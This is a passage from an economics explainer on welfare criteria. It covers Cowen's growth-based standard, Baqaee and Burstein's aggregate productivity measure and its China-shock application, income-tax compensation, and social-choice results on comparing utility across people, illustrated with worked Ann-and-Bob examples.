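Compounding helps only if a policy changes the growth *rate*. If the trade reform raises output once and leaves growth at 1%, Ann's successors will have 21.6 units after a century, still a fifth less than the 27 they would have had without the reform. Economists disagree about which policies have lasting effects on growth. In the model Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, an economy recovers from a one-off loss and long-run growth depends on new technology. In models with increasing returns, associated with Paul Romer, a larger economy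 produces more ideas and grows faster, so any loss compounds.

Cowen replies that if there is some chance the second view is right, most policies affect *expected* growth. That is a fair point, but it doesn't establish whether a given policy raises or lowers expected growth. He admits that economists have a good idea of which policies damage growth but know much less about which ones will raise it substantially. So his criterion probably rules out a number of bad policies but leaves many ordinary disputes open.

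Besides growth, Cowen's standards include nearly absolute human rights, which policies may not violate for the sake of growth. One of his own examples shows why he needs such a limit. If the rich earn 8% a year on their wealth, the poor earn 1%, and a fifth of the gains of the rich eventually reach the poor, then the poor get 1.6% from wealth in rich hands and only 1% from their own. Maximising growth could therefore mean taking from the poor to give to the rich. Cowen suggests that a right might forbid this, but he calls rights "a kind of placeholder" and does not set out their scope. He doesn't object to modest taxes, so his account of rights has to distinguish a tax on Bob from a seizure of Ann's savings.

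### Disagreement about what counts as wealth

A reviewer of *Stubborn Attachments* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that Cowen assumes people will agree on what Wealth Plus means, when Arrow's problem arises because they don't agree. Saverocity's reviewer applies the same point to the environment. Someone who gives the environment a high weight may see Wealth Plus stagnate or fall while it compounds by Cowen's measure.

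Suppose one policy would triple consumption over several decades but halve the quality of the environment, while another would double consumption and leave the environment unchanged. Let each person's version of Wealth Plus be C^(1−w) × E^w, where C and E are consumption and environmental quality relative to today, and w is the weight that person gives the environment.

| Weight on the environment | Triple consumption, half the environment | Double consumption, same environment |
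|---|---|---|
| Ann: 0.2 | 2.10 | 1.74 |
| Bob: 0.7 | 0.86 | 1.23 |

Ann prefers the first policy, while Bob prefers the second and thinks the first would leave society poorer than it is today. To say which policy maximises Wealth Plus, someone must choose a weight, and choosing it means combining Ann's and Bob's preferences.

Cowen's best reply is that his argument only has to hold for large differences. If one society has three to five times the living standard of another, he says, the richer one is better, and it usually also has more art, longer lives and more freedom to choose how to live. This is plausible for Denmark and Burkina Faso, but governments rarely choose between options that far apart, and long-run differences of that size may come with large environmental differences too. Cowen concedes that his book gives little guidance on weighing human interests against those of nature.

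Cowen argued that societies should spend less on prolonging the lives of the elderly, partly because new lives replace some of the value lost. The philosopher Agnes Callard denied that a new person replaces any of it. Cowen answered that if lives are not comparable, nobody can rank social states meaningfully, and if they are, compounding growth gives a decisive answer. Neither half of this reply is convincing. Callard pointed out that a society can ask how much medical care it owes each person without putting a value on anyone's life. And a utilitarian who does compare lives might still prefer to help the poor now if people in the future will be rich anyway.

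### Losers who do not live to see the gains

Suppose the trade reform does raise growth from 1% to 2%, and Ann's consumption grows with the economy. Her consumption starts at 8 units instead of 10 and takes about 23 years to reach the level it would have had without the reform. Her total consumption since the reform catches up only after about 41 years. If she is 50 when the reform begins, it will probably leave her worse off over her lifetime.

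Cowen accepts that such lags happen. He notes that many British workers saw no significant rise in real wages until the 1840s, decades after the industrial revolution began. He still thinks Britain was right to industrialise, because industrialisation led to the greatest rise in living standards in history. He adds that the poorest fifth of a population has usually shared in growth over the long run, that rich countries offer migrants far higher wages, and that growth in China and India has reduced global inequality.

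These are good reasons to expect growth to help poor people in general, but they do not show that it compensates the particular people it hurt. A worker who died in 1820 gained nothing from the wages of 1850. Cowen can reply that later generations gained much more than that worker lost. That may well be true, but it compares some people's gains with another's loss, and agreement on the benefits of growth was supposed to make such comparisons unnecessary.

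Joshua Kim, a sociologist who took part in the same exchange as Callard, asked why today's poor should wait. He argued that even mediocre policies will probably make our grandchildren much richer than we are, so he would give up some growth for better community colleges and a higher minimum wage. Cowen answered that wise spending on education also raises growth, which removes the conflict in some cases. Where the conflict remains, the answer to Kim's question depends on how much a given gain is worth to a poor person now compared with a richer person later, which a growth rate does not measure.

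## Aggregate productivity as a criterion

Real GDP and the sum of compensating variations value goods at market prices, and those prices depend on who has the money. An alternative is to measure a policy's gains by how much labour, land and machinery the economy could do without while leaving everyone as well off as they were before the policy.

In *The Coefficient of Resource Utilization*, Debreu (1951) used this idea to measure the "dead loss" of an economy that is not Pareto efficient. The coefficient is the smallest fraction of the economy's resources that, used efficiently, would keep everybody as well off as they are now. In the fruit example, Ann has two apples, Bob has one orange, and each has the utility function √a + √o. About 51% of each kind of fruit would be enough to give them the same utilities, if Ann got two-thirds of it and Bob got a third. Debreu's coefficient is therefore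 about 0.51, which means nearly half the fruit is wasted.

The French economist Maurice Allais measured the same kind of loss as the largest amount of a single good that the economy could give up without making anyone worse off. The result can depend on which good the analyst picks. Debreu avoided that choice by shrinking all resources in proportion. Both methods compare an economy with its own potential. Baqaee and Burstein adapt them to compare an economy before and after a change, such as a new policy, a new technology or the growth of a trading partner.

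### Shrinking the feasible set

Let cₕ(0) be what household h consumes under the status quo. After a change t, let C(t, Z) be the set of allocations that lump-sum transfers could bring about if every unit of labour, land and capital did the work of Z units. Aggregate productivity is

A(t) = max {Z : some c in C(t, 1/Z) has cₕ ⪰ₕ cₕ(0) for every h},

where ⪰ₕ means "at least as good, for household h". In words, the analyst shrinks all the economy's resources after the change until no division of what remains could keep everyone at least as well off as under the status quo. A(t) is the largest factor by which resources can shrink before that happens. A score of 1.01 means that the economy could throw away about 1% of every resource and still compensate everybody. A score below 1 means that full compensation would need more resources than the economy has.

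The definition also works when transfers are costly or impossible. The set C then contains only the allocations that the government can reach with its available tools. The table gives the scores of the three policies for Ann and Bob under three assumptions about transfers.

| Policy | Free transfers | A third of each transfer lost | No transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo (10, 40) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
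| Trade reform (8, 52) | 1.2 | 1.16 | 0.8 |
| Transfer reform (20, 25) | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.625 |

With free transfers, the trade reform scores 60/50 = 1.2, because the economy could lose 10 of its 60 units and still divide the other 50 as before. The transfer reform leaves only 45 of the 50 units needed for that division, so it scores 45/50 = 0.9.

If a third of every transfer is lost, Bob can give up about 5.5 units after the trade reform so that Ann receives about 3.6. Ann then has 11.6 units and Bob has 46.5, which is 1.16 times what each had under the status quo. Without transfers, the trade reform leaves Ann at 8, and the economy would have to grow by a quarter to bring her back to 10. The transfer reform leaves Bob at 25, and the economy would have to grow by 60% to bring him back to 40.

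A policy scores above 1 with free transfers when it passes Kaldor's test, but with no transfers it does so only if the policy itself makes everyone better off. Aggregate productivity is therefore a numerical version of Kaldor's test in the first case and of the Pareto comparison in the second. Realistic tax systems fall between these two extremes.

### Why a pure transfer scores zero

The sum of compensating variations has a similar form. Baqaee and Burstein rewrite it as the economy's total income after the change divided by the total income people would need, at the new prices, to regain their old utility. This method shrinks the economy's budget instead of its feasible set. In a competitive economy, total income at market prices can buy anything the economy can produce, and also some combinations of goods it cannot produce, so the budget can shrink at least as far as the feasible set can.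 Baqaee and Burstein prove that, for changes in technology in a competitive economy, the cost–benefit score is never lower than aggregate productivity and is usually higher.

A pure transfer between two efficient allocations doesn't change the feasible set. Since the old allocation lies on the edge of that set, any shrinkage would make somebody worse off than before, so A = 1. Baqaee and Burstein report changes in log A, so the reported change is zero. In the Boadway example, a pure transfer appeared to create a gain of 1.5%, but aggregate productivity does not change. It would fall by 1% if 1% of each good disappeared during the transfer.

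The measure uses only ordinal preferences, so an analyst can relabel anyone's utility numbers without changing the result. Baqaee and Burstein (2026), in *Aggregate Welfare with Discrete Choice*, illustrate this with a model of the US Interstate Highway System. When they replaced one utility scale with another that represented the same preferences, their estimates of the system's effect on average utility varied erratically, but their estimate of aggregate productivity stayed the same.

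### The compensated agent

Calculating A(t) directly requires searching through many possible transfers. Baqaee and Burstein show that an economist can usually solve a simpler problem with one fictional consumer instead.

They start with each person's consumption equivalent, ũₕ, the number by which one could divide a person's consumption and leave them exactly as well off as under the status quo:

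uₕ(cₕ/ũₕ) = uₕ(cₕ(0)).

With a single good, this is new consumption divided by old. Ann's consumption equivalent under the trade reform is 8/10 = 0.8, and Bob's is 52/40 = 1.3. The fictional consumer, whom Baqaee and Burstein call the compensated representative agent, has the utility function

U(c) = min {ũ₁(c₁), …, ũ_H(c_H)},

where H is the number of households.

This agent gets no benefit from raising anyone's consumption equivalent above the lowest one, so it divides the economy's output to make everyone's consumption equivalent the same. After the trade reform, it would give Ann 12 units and Bob 48, which is 1.2 times what each had before. Dividing everything by 1.2 returns both to the status quo, so the agent's utility equals the aggregate productivity score. The same argument works with many goods, although people may then regain their old level of satisfaction with different bundles.

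The theorem requires that transfers can make everyone exactly as well off as before. It also requires that markups and taxes in the agent's economy stay the same when all its resources shrink in proportion. When both conditions hold, economists can apply a formula for a one-consumer economy to this agent.

The agent's utility depends on whoever has gained least relative to the status quo, who may not be the poorest person. If a policy doubled Ann's 10 units and took one of Bob's 40, the agent's utility would fall from 1 to 0.975. Baqaee and Burstein use the agent's division of 12 and 48 only to find out how much is left over, and do not recommend it as a policy.

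### When the measures agree

People with homothetic preferences divide their spending between goods in the same proportions at every income. If everyone has the same homothetic preferences and faces the same relative prices, then real GDP, the cost–benefit measure and aggregate productivity all show the same change. Baqaee and Burstein call this a "miraculous consensus". Under these conditions, moving money between people changes neither total demand nor prices, so it doesn't matter whether the analyst shrinks the feasible set, the budget or total consumption.

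In a competitive economy, the three measures also agree about small changes in technology when tastes differ. This follows from a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Let λᵢ be producer i's sales divided by total final spending, and let zᵢ be the producer's productivity. Then

Δ log A ≈ Σ λᵢ Δ log zᵢ.

If steel sales equal 2% of total spending and steelmakers become 10% more productive, aggregate productivity rises by about 0.2%. Hulten proved this relationship for real GDP. It also holds for aggregate productivity because the compensated agent's economy has the same prices and sales as the real one at the status quo. An analyst can therefore estimate the effect from observed sales without knowing anyone's tastes.

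Agreement breaks down when changes are large. In one of Baqaee and Burstein's examples, people consume goods that can move between regions and services that cannot. Suppose two regions, North and South, are equally rich, and everyone has Cobb–Douglas preferences and spends half their income on goods and half on local services. The supply of services then halves in North and doubles in South. Each region's services make up a quarter of total spending, so real GDP changes by a factor of 0.5^0.25 × 2^0.25 = 1, meaning it stays the same.

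But keeping people in North as well off as before would take twice as many goods, because goods are the only thing anyone can send them. People in South could manage with half as many. If each region started with half the goods, full compensation would take 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 times the total supply. Scaling services along with goods gives A = 1/√1.25, or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. For changes of 1% up and 1% down, the fall would be only about 0.0025%, so Hulten's approximation would be very accurate.

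When prices differ from marginal costs, the measures can disagree even about small changes. Moving income to someone who pays high markups raises real GDP, but it does not raise aggregate productivity if the economy was already efficient. Baqaee and Burstein also derive a formula for the waste that markups cause. For goods made from labour alone, the loss is roughly

½ × the average over households of θₕ × Var(log μₕ),

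where μₕ are the markups household h pays on different goods, Var is their variance, and θₕ measures how readily the household switches between goods. The average gives richer households more weight.

If everyone spends half their budget on goods with no markup and half on goods with a 20% markup, and θ is 4, the loss is about 1.7% of resources. If Ann instead pays a 20% markup on everything and Bob pays none, the loss is zero, because a uniform markup works like a lump-sum tax on Ann and doesn't distort her choices between goods. The measure therefore leaves out one objection to monopolies, which is that they take money from customers.

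### Paying compensation with distorting taxes

Most governments would have to compensate losers with taxes that change behaviour. If the economy starts out competitive and the available taxes can compensate everyone exactly, Hulten's approximation still holds for small changes. For larger changes, the analyst subtracts the deadweight loss of the taxes, which grows roughly with the square of the tax rate.

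Baqaee and Burstein illustrate this with a country that closes itself to trade. The government taxes everyone's consumption to compensate the household that loses more, and the tax leads people to work less. If consumption and leisure each account for half the value of people's time, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, their formula gives a loss of about 0.06% of resources from a 10% tax and 0.25% from a 20% tax. With an elasticity of 3, the losses are six times as large.

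These losses are small because a single tax can reach the person who needs help. When no available tool can reach the losers, the score depends on the group that remains worst off.

### The China shock

Baqaee and Burstein apply the measure to the effect of China's growth on the United States. Their model has nine regions and 30 industries, and they fit it to trade data for 2008. Each industry uses capital and low-, medium- and high-skilled labour. The owners of each type of labour or capital count as a separate household, and all American households buy goods in the same proportions.

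China's share of world GDP rose from about 5% in 2008 to 18% in 2023. To reproduce this rise, Baqaee and Burstein roughly triple the productivity of Chinese labour and capital in their model and work out whether the United States could compensate its own losers. The test does not require people in other countries to be as well off as before.

They consider four sets of tools:

- a uniform import tariff and unrestricted lump-sum transfers;
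- a tariff, with any extra revenue going to whichever households the government chooses;
- a tariff, with any extra revenue going to all households in proportion to their earlier incomes;
- no tools at all.

In the model, other countries match any American tariff. A tariff could benefit the United States even if China had not grown, so wherever tariffs are available, the model starts from the tariff that maximises American consumption. That tariff is 2.3% if labour and capital cannot move between industries and 1% if they can.

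The table gives the change in aggregate productivity in log points and the rise in the tariff in percentage points. For small changes, log points are close to percentages.

| Tools | Productivity, immobile | Tariff, immobile | Productivity, mobile | Tariff, mobile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff and lump-sum transfers | +0.8 | +0.1 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Tariff with targeted rebates | −1.0 | +7.4 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
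| Tariff with untargeted rebates | −17.9 | +11.4 | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| None | −23.5 | – | +0.8 | – |

With lump-sum transfers, the United States gains about 1% whether or not workers can change industries. Total American consumption rises by the same percentage, since all American households buy the same bundle. If workers can change industries, the other tools give almost the same result, because wages stay similar across industries and hardly anyone needs compensation.

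If workers cannot move, real wages fall in some industries. A government that can target its rebates must raise the tariff by 7.4 points to pay for compensation, and the resulting trade war turns the gain into a small loss. With untargeted rebates, most of the extra revenue goes to people who do not need it, so even a much higher tariff leaves some workers well short of their old living standard. If the government has no tools for compensation, the score is the change in real income for the group that loses most, textile and leather workers, whose real wages fall by 23.5 log points, or about 21%.

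Baqaee and Burstein chose the simple and very different cases in the table to show that the available tools matter, not to estimate how much China's growth actually cost the United States. None of the four cases includes the American income tax or unemployment insurance. It is also unrealistic to assume that nobody could leave the textile industry in 15 years, or that everyone could leave at no cost. But the exercise shows how much a cost–benefit study can miss by assuming free transfers. The same shock in the same model gives a gain of 0.8 or a loss of 23.5, depending on whether anyone can pay the losers.

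### Dependence on the status quo

From a given starting point, aggregate productivity assigns every policy a number, so its ranking is complete and cannot contain cycles. It can do this without cardinal utilities because, like the compensation tests, it violates Arrow's independence condition.

However, the ranking can change with the starting point. The table scores each of the three policies for Ann and Bob from each possible status quo, without transfers.

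| Policy already in place | Score of (10, 40) | Score of (8, 52) | Score of (20, 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 40) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| (8, 52) | 0.77 | 1 | 0.48 |
| (20, 25) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1 |

The criterion ranks whichever policy is already in place first, so it counts against both adopting the trade reform and repealing it later. Repeal would score 0.77, because Bob would lose nearly a quarter of his consumption.

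With free transfers and a single good, the starting point makes no difference because policies always rank by total output. With several goods, the starting point can matter even when transfers are free. Suppose policy 1 produces one unit of good 1 and two of good 2, all for Ann. Policy 2 produces two units of good 1 and one of good 2, all for Bob. If a person has a units of good 1 and b units of good 2, the utility is a^0.75 × b^0.25 for Ann and a^0.25 × b^0.75 for Bob.

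Under policy 1, Ann's utility is 1.19. If she received everything under policy 2, it would be 1.68, and Bob, who started with nothing, would need no compensation. The move to policy 2 therefore scores 1.68/1.19 = 1.41. But if Bob has everything once policy 2 is in place, the same calculation for him scores the return to policy 1 at 1.41 too. This is a Scitovsky reversal, and a government that made both moves would record two gains of 41% and end where it began. The reversal depends on compensation not being paid. If Ann actually received everything under policy 2, going back to policy 1 would score only 0.71.

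Baqaee and Burstein acknowledge this dependence and compare it to Scitovsky's result, but they regard it as part of the measure's appeal. They argue that the analyst cannot choose a convenient status quo, because the status quo is the allocation people actually have. They also think that how a society reaches an allocation matters. If everyone has the same utility function, a utilitarian is indifferent to a policy that makes people swap their consumption, even though some lose a great deal. A criterion based on whether everyone could agree to a change takes the losers' objection into account.

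This reply works only when transfers are limited. If Ann and Bob swap places, so that Ann has 40 units and Bob has 10, the change scores 0.25 without transfers. With free transfers it scores 1, because the government *could* swap them back. The measure then shows no change in productivity, just as the utilitarian sum shows no change in welfare. Accounting for the objection requires either limits on transfers or actual compensation.

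The reply also doesn't answer Arrow's complaint about sanctifying the status quo, because a starting point can be unfair even if the analyst didn't choose it. If Bob had stolen 15 of his 40 units from Ann, returning them would score 25/40 = 0.625 without transfers.

Baqaee and Burstein note that people's concern for others can enter the calculation. Suppose Ann consumes 10 units and Bob 40, and each gives a weight of 0.7 to the log of their own consumption and 0.3 to the log of the other's. Both would then prefer that Ann have 15 and Bob 35. The status quo is therefore inefficient, and with a better division the economy could discard about 3% of its output without making either of them worse off. If the weights were equal, it could discard a fifth, since 40 units divided equally would be as good for both as the current 50. If Bob stands for many rich people, however, they may all choose not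 to give voluntarily, because one person's gift makes so little difference.

But if Bob's weight on Ann were 0.2 or less, the status quo would be efficient, however much Ann disliked it, because inequality counts as waste only to the extent that the person who benefits from it also objects to it.

### The surplus and the veto

With free transfers, the trade reform scores 1.2 however Ann and Bob divide the surplus of ten units, and even if Bob pays nothing and Ann stays at 8. Baqaee and Burstein regard it as an advantage that the score does not depend on the division, because this separates the question of whether there is a surplus from the question of who should have it. In the January 2026 version of their paper, they call the first "a purely positive question", meaning a question of fact.

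That is a fair description of the measure. But a government that chooses policies by it is making a value judgement, and some of their companion papers do assume a policymaker who maximises aggregate productivity. Such a policymaker would accept an uncompensated loss for Ann whenever transfers are possible, whether or not they happen. An analyst judging what a policy will actually do to people should leave out any transfer the government does not intend to make.

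Leaving out transfers creates the opposite problem. A policy then scores below 1 if it hurts even one household, and the score depends only on whoever loses the largest share of their consumption. A reform that doubled the incomes of a million people and cut one person's by 1% would score 0.99, the same as a reform that cut everyone's income by 1%. Similarly, the number of textile workers has no effect on the figure of −23.5.

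A small group can have this power even when transfers are free. Baqaee and Burstein show that if some household buys only imported goods, closing the country to trade reduces aggregate productivity to zero, because no quantity of domestic goods could make up for that household's loss. Few real households are so inflexible, but the example shows that the measure can be very sensitive to the tastes of people who are hard to compensate.

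These results follow from refusing to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. A score below 1 without transfers is therefore best read as a warning that someone will lose, and as a measure of the largest proportional loss. It is a reason to reject a policy that helps a million people only if one thinks that every loser should have a veto.

### Compensation through the income tax

Schulz, Tsyvinski and Werquin (2023), in *Generalized compensation principle*, ask whether a government could compensate people by changing its income tax instead of using tariffs or lump-sum payments. They look for a tax reform that returns everyone to exactly their old level of utility after a shock to wages. If the reform leaves the government with a budget surplus, the gains are large enough to compensate the losers. The surplus or deficit measures the total gain or loss in money, whereas Baqaee and Burstein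 measure it in resources.

If wages do not respond to the tax reform, the tax cut that compensates a worker for a lower wage is simple to calculate. Suppose a worker earns $60,000 and faces a marginal tax rate of 23%. A 1% fall in the wage costs $600 before tax and about $460 after it, so a tax cut of about $460 restores the worker's old utility. The reform may also change the marginal tax rate, and so the number of hours the worker chooses. Because the worker had already chosen the best number of hours, a small change in hours has almost no effect on utility, but it does affect tax revenue and therefore the surplus.

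When wages do respond, compensation has side effects. A large tax cut for people earning $60,000 lets people earning slightly less reduce their tax bill by earning more. They work more, which drives down their own wages and changes other people's. They then need compensation too, which changes behaviour again. Schulz and colleagues derive a formula that accounts for all these rounds. It gives a smaller tax cut to the workers the shock hit and spreads other cuts over people with lower incomes.

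The formula is exact only for very small shocks. In simulations of a shock to middle-class wages, it made up for at least 95% of the welfare losses when wages fell by 1%, but only 78% when they fell by 5% and 53% when they fell by 10%. It would therefore be much less reliable for a shock as large as the one to textile workers in the China exercise.

Schulz and colleagues apply the formula to industrial robots in the United States, using earlier estimates of how wages change with one more robot per thousand workers, roughly the increase between 1990 and 2007. To be compensated, workers at the 10th percentile of the wage distribution would need their average tax rate cut by 0.7 percentage points. Compensating everyone would leave the government with a deficit of $145 per person, so the robots fail the test.

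An income tax can be a more precise tool than a tariff, but it treats everyone with the same income alike. This causes no difficulty in the model, because people with the same income also have the same skill and suffer the same shock. But a textile worker and a nurse may have earned the same before the China shock, and only the textile worker lost from it. An income tax that fully compensated the textile worker would also pay people who had lost nothing, and the government would need enough revenue for both.

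## Cardinal utility and comparisons between people

Aggregate productivity, the compensation tests and Arrow's framework all avoid weighing Ann's loss against Bob's gain. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), so his rules use only people's rankings. In 1970 Sen asked what a society could do with richer information about utility. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call using such information the most promising way to escape Arrow's theorem.

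### Sen's framework

In Sen's framework, the input is a list of utility functions, one for each person, instead of a list of rankings. The number uᵢ(x) is person i's utility in state x. An aggregation rule turns each list into a social ordering. (Sen called this kind of rule a "social welfare functional".)

The numbers may look more precise than anyone can justify. An analyst therefore adds an assumption about measurement, specifying which rescalings leave the numbers' meaning unchanged. If two lists differ only by a permitted rescaling, the rule must produce the same social ordering for both. In the table, a can be any number and b any positive number.

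| Assumption | Permitted rescalings | Example of a meaningful statement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal utility, no comparison | Any increasing function for each person | Ann prefers x to y |
| Cardinal utility, no comparison | aᵢ + bᵢuᵢ | Ann's gain from x to y is twice her gain from y to z |
| Comparable levels | The same increasing function for everyone | Ann is worse off than Bob |
| Comparable gains | aᵢ + buᵢ | Ann gains more than Bob loses |
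| Full comparability | a + buᵢ | Ann is worse off than Bob and gains more than he loses |

Arrow's framework corresponds to the top row. Sen's version of independence requires that the ranking of two states depend only on people's utilities in those states. Arrow's own condition combines this requirement with the assumption that utility is ordinal and not comparable between people, as d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) point out in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*. An analyst can therefore drop the assumption about utility and keep the rest of the condition.

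### Why cardinal utility is not enough

Suppose that Ann's and Bob's choices between gambles show that the logarithm of consumption is a cardinal utility for each of them. The utilitarian sums are then 6.21 for the transfer reform, 6.03 for the trade reform and 5.99 for the status quo, as in the first section. If the analyst cannot compare the two people's utilities, multiplying Ann's utility by ten is a permitted rescaling. The sums become 33.2, 24.7 and 26.7, in the same order, so the status quo now ranks above the trade reform. Multiplying by 1.18 would be enough to reverse their ranking. Because a permitted rescaling can change the social ranking, the analyst cannot use the rule of adding utilities without comparing the two people.

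Sen proved that when utility is cardinal but can't be compared between people, any rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, independence of irrelevant alternatives and weak Pareto still has a dictator.

To see why, suppose there are two lists of utility functions, and each person ranks x and y the same way in both. Ann's utilities from x and y are 2 and 3 in the first list and 10 and 50 in the second. The permitted rescaling 40u − 70 turns 2 into 10 and 3 into 50, and a similar one exists for everybody else. The rule must therefore rank x and y the same way for both lists, so it can use only each person's ranking of the two states. That is Arrow's independence condition, so his theorem applies.

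*Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts 2006) explains why cardinal utility does not avoid Arrow's result unless utility can also be compared between people. Cardinal utility lets an analyst compare the sizes of two of Ann's gains, but that comparison involves at least three states. Arrow's independence condition requires that the social ranking of any two states depend only on information about those two.

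### Comparable gains and the utilitarian sum

If gains in utility can be compared between people, an analyst who multiplies Ann's utility by ten must do the same to Bob's, and the ranking of policies by total utility does not change. Adding a constant to Ann's utility alone doesn't change the ranking either, because it raises every policy's total by the same amount.

D'Aspremont and Gevers proved in 1977 that the utilitarian sum is the only rule that satisfies these conditions:

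- The rule accepts every list of utility functions.
- Independence holds, and two states tie if everyone has the same utility in both.
- Weak Pareto holds.
- Anonymity holds, so exchanging two people's utilities makes no difference.
- Gains are comparable, but levels are not.

The proof uses an argument by the mathematician John Milnor. Suppose Ann and Bob have utilities (1, 5) in one state and (4, 2) in another, so that both totals are 6. By anonymity, the second state ties with (2, 4). Subtracting 1 from Ann's utility and 4 from Bob's in both (1, 5) and (2, 4) is a permitted rescaling, and it leaves (0, 1) and (1, 0). These tie by anonymity, so the original states tie as well. A state with utilities (2, 6) beats (1, 5) by weak Pareto, so it also beats (4, 2). The same steps work for any number of people.

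Without anonymity, the rule can give people different weights. It ranks one state above another whenever the first has a higher weighted sum of utilities, though other facts about the states may break ties.

An analyst who knows only how people's gains and losses rank by size cannot always tell whether a policy raises total utility. Suppose a policy helps Ann and hurts Bob and Carol, and Ann's gain is larger than Bob's loss, which is larger than Carol's. If the gain is 3 and the losses are 2 and 1.5, the total change is −0.5. If the gain is 5 and the losses are the same, it is +1.5. Roberts proves that if the analyst may use only the order of the gains and losses between two states, the only rule left that is not a dictatorship adds up the utilities of two people and ignores everyone else.

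The usual theorem avoids this result by using other states to construct the utility scale. If some third state would raise Bob's utility by exactly as much as the policy lowers Carol's, the analyst can express the combined loss as a single change for Bob and compare it with Ann's gain. So even the utilitarian sum depends on options that nobody is considering.

### Comparable levels, maximin and leximin

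Now suppose that only utility levels can be compared between people, and that people with more consumption are better off. From lowest to highest, the levels are Ann's after the trade reform, Ann's under the status quo, Bob's under the status quo, and Bob's after the reform. The utilities 1, 2, 3 and 100 fit this order and give totals of 5 for the status quo and 101 for the reform. The utilities 1, 98, 99 and 100 also fit, but give totals of 197 and 101. A utilitarian sum is therefore not allowed, because its ranking of the two policies depends on which of these sets of numbers is used.

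The maximin rule ranks states by the utility of the worst-off person. Here that person is Ann, who has 20 units under the transfer reform, 10 under the status quo and 8 under the trade reform, so maximin ranks them in that order. Rescaling everyone's utility in the same way cannot change this ranking. But maximin requires more than the ability to compare people's gains. If consumption is the measure of utility and the analyst adds 100 to Ann's numbers, Bob becomes the worst-off person under every policy and the ranking reverses.

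Maximin treats (10, 40) and (10, 50) as equally good, although the second is a Pareto improvement. Leximin avoids this by comparing the next-worst-off people whenever the worst-off are tied. The two rules give the same result for the three policies.

Roberts found that when only utility levels can be compared between people, Arrow's other conditions reduce a state's score to one person's utility. That person may be identified by name or by rank in utility. Anonymity rules out names, which leaves positions such as the worst-off, the median and the best-off. A weak requirement to favour people with less utility then selects the worst-off, which gives maximin.

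D'Aspremont and Gevers derive leximin for three or more people from comparable levels and the following conditions on a ranking of utility lists:

- Strict Pareto: every Pareto improvement ranks higher.
- Separability: people who have the same utility in both states do not affect how society ranks them.
- Minimal symmetry: for any two people, there is some case where one gains, the other loses and society is indifferent.
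- Minimal equity: in at least one conflict between two people, society does not side against the one who is worse off in both states.

Minimal equity leads to leximin, though it sounds much milder, because level comparisons contain no information about the size of a gain or loss. Suppose society rejects the trade reform because Ann's utility would fall from 10 to 8, even though Bob's would rise from 40 to 52. An increasing function can turn 8 into 9.99 and 52 into a million while leaving 10 and 40 unchanged. Society must then also reject a change that lowers Ann's utility by a hundredth of a unit and raises Bob's to a million. Critics of maximin and leximin object to this priority for tiny gains to the worst-off, but a rule that weighs the size of gains needs more information than level comparisons provide.

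### What full comparability adds

Full comparability allows compromises between summing utilities and maximin. For example, a rule can count the worse-off person's utility twice and the better-off person's once. With logarithmic utilities, the transfer reform scores 9.21, the status quo 8.29 and the trade reform 8.11. This ranking agrees with maximin, but unlike maximin, the rule would accept a small loss for Ann if Bob gained enough.

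Roberts shows that such compromises are still quite restricted. If society is indifferent between the utilities (10, 10) and (8, 14), it must also be indifferent between (10, 10) and either (9, 12) or (6, 18), because halving or doubling every difference in utility must not change the ranking. Society therefore cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. Adding the same constant to everyone's utility must not change the ranking either, so the rule cannot treat conflicts among destitute people differently from conflicts among rich people. To do that, an analyst needs a fixed reference point, such as the utility of someone at the poverty line.

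A fixed zero for utility can also replace some comparisons between people. Adding the logarithms of people's consumption gives the same ranking as multiplying their consumption, and the products are 416 for the trade reform, 400 for the status quo and 500 for the transfer reform. If consumption itself is the measure of utility, multiplying Ann's numbers by ten multiplies all three products by ten and doesn't change the ranking. D'Aspremont and Gevers show that when utilities are positive and each person's unit is arbitrary, continuity, strict Pareto and anonymity lead to this product rule. But the ranking now depends on where zero is set. Adding ten to Ann's numbers gives products of 936, 800 and 750, which puts the transfer reform last.

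### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi tried to derive the utilitarian sum from the theory of choice under risk. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered lotteries over social states, such as a 50% chance of the trade reform and a 50% chance of the transfer reform. His theorem has three premises:

1. Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
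2. Society's ranking of lotteries satisfies the same axioms.
3. If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does society. If somebody also finds it strictly better, society does too.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some cardinal utility function. The axioms require a complete and transitive ranking that does not jump when probabilities change slightly. They also require that mixing each of two lotteries with the same chance of a third does not change which one is preferred. For example, if Ann is indifferent between 10 units of consumption for certain and an even chance of 5 or 20, her utility function could be the logarithm of consumption.

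Harsanyi concluded that society must rank states by a weighted sum of these utilities:

W(x) = λ₁u₁(x) + … + λₙuₙ(x), with every λ positive.

By the third premise, society is indifferent between two lotteries if each person's expected utility is the same in both, so W can depend only on people's utilities. An even chance of two states gives each person the average of their utilities in those states. By the second premise, it must give society the average of W in those states. A function that always turns averages into averages must be linear.

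This does not contradict Sen's theorem, because Harsanyi's premises concern a single set of preferences. If someone multiplies Ann's utility by ten, dividing her weight by ten restores the old ranking. The weights therefore express the comparison between people, and the premises do not determine them. With logarithmic utilities, the ranking of the three policies depends on Ann's weight relative to Bob's.

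| Ann's weight divided by Bob's | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Below 0.68 | Trade reform, status quo, transfer reform |
| 0.68 to 0.80 | Trade reform, transfer reform, status quo |
| 0.80 to 1.18 | Transfer reform, trade reform, status quo |
| Above 1.18 | Transfer reform, status quo, trade reform |

The theorem rules out putting the status quo first, but either reform can win.

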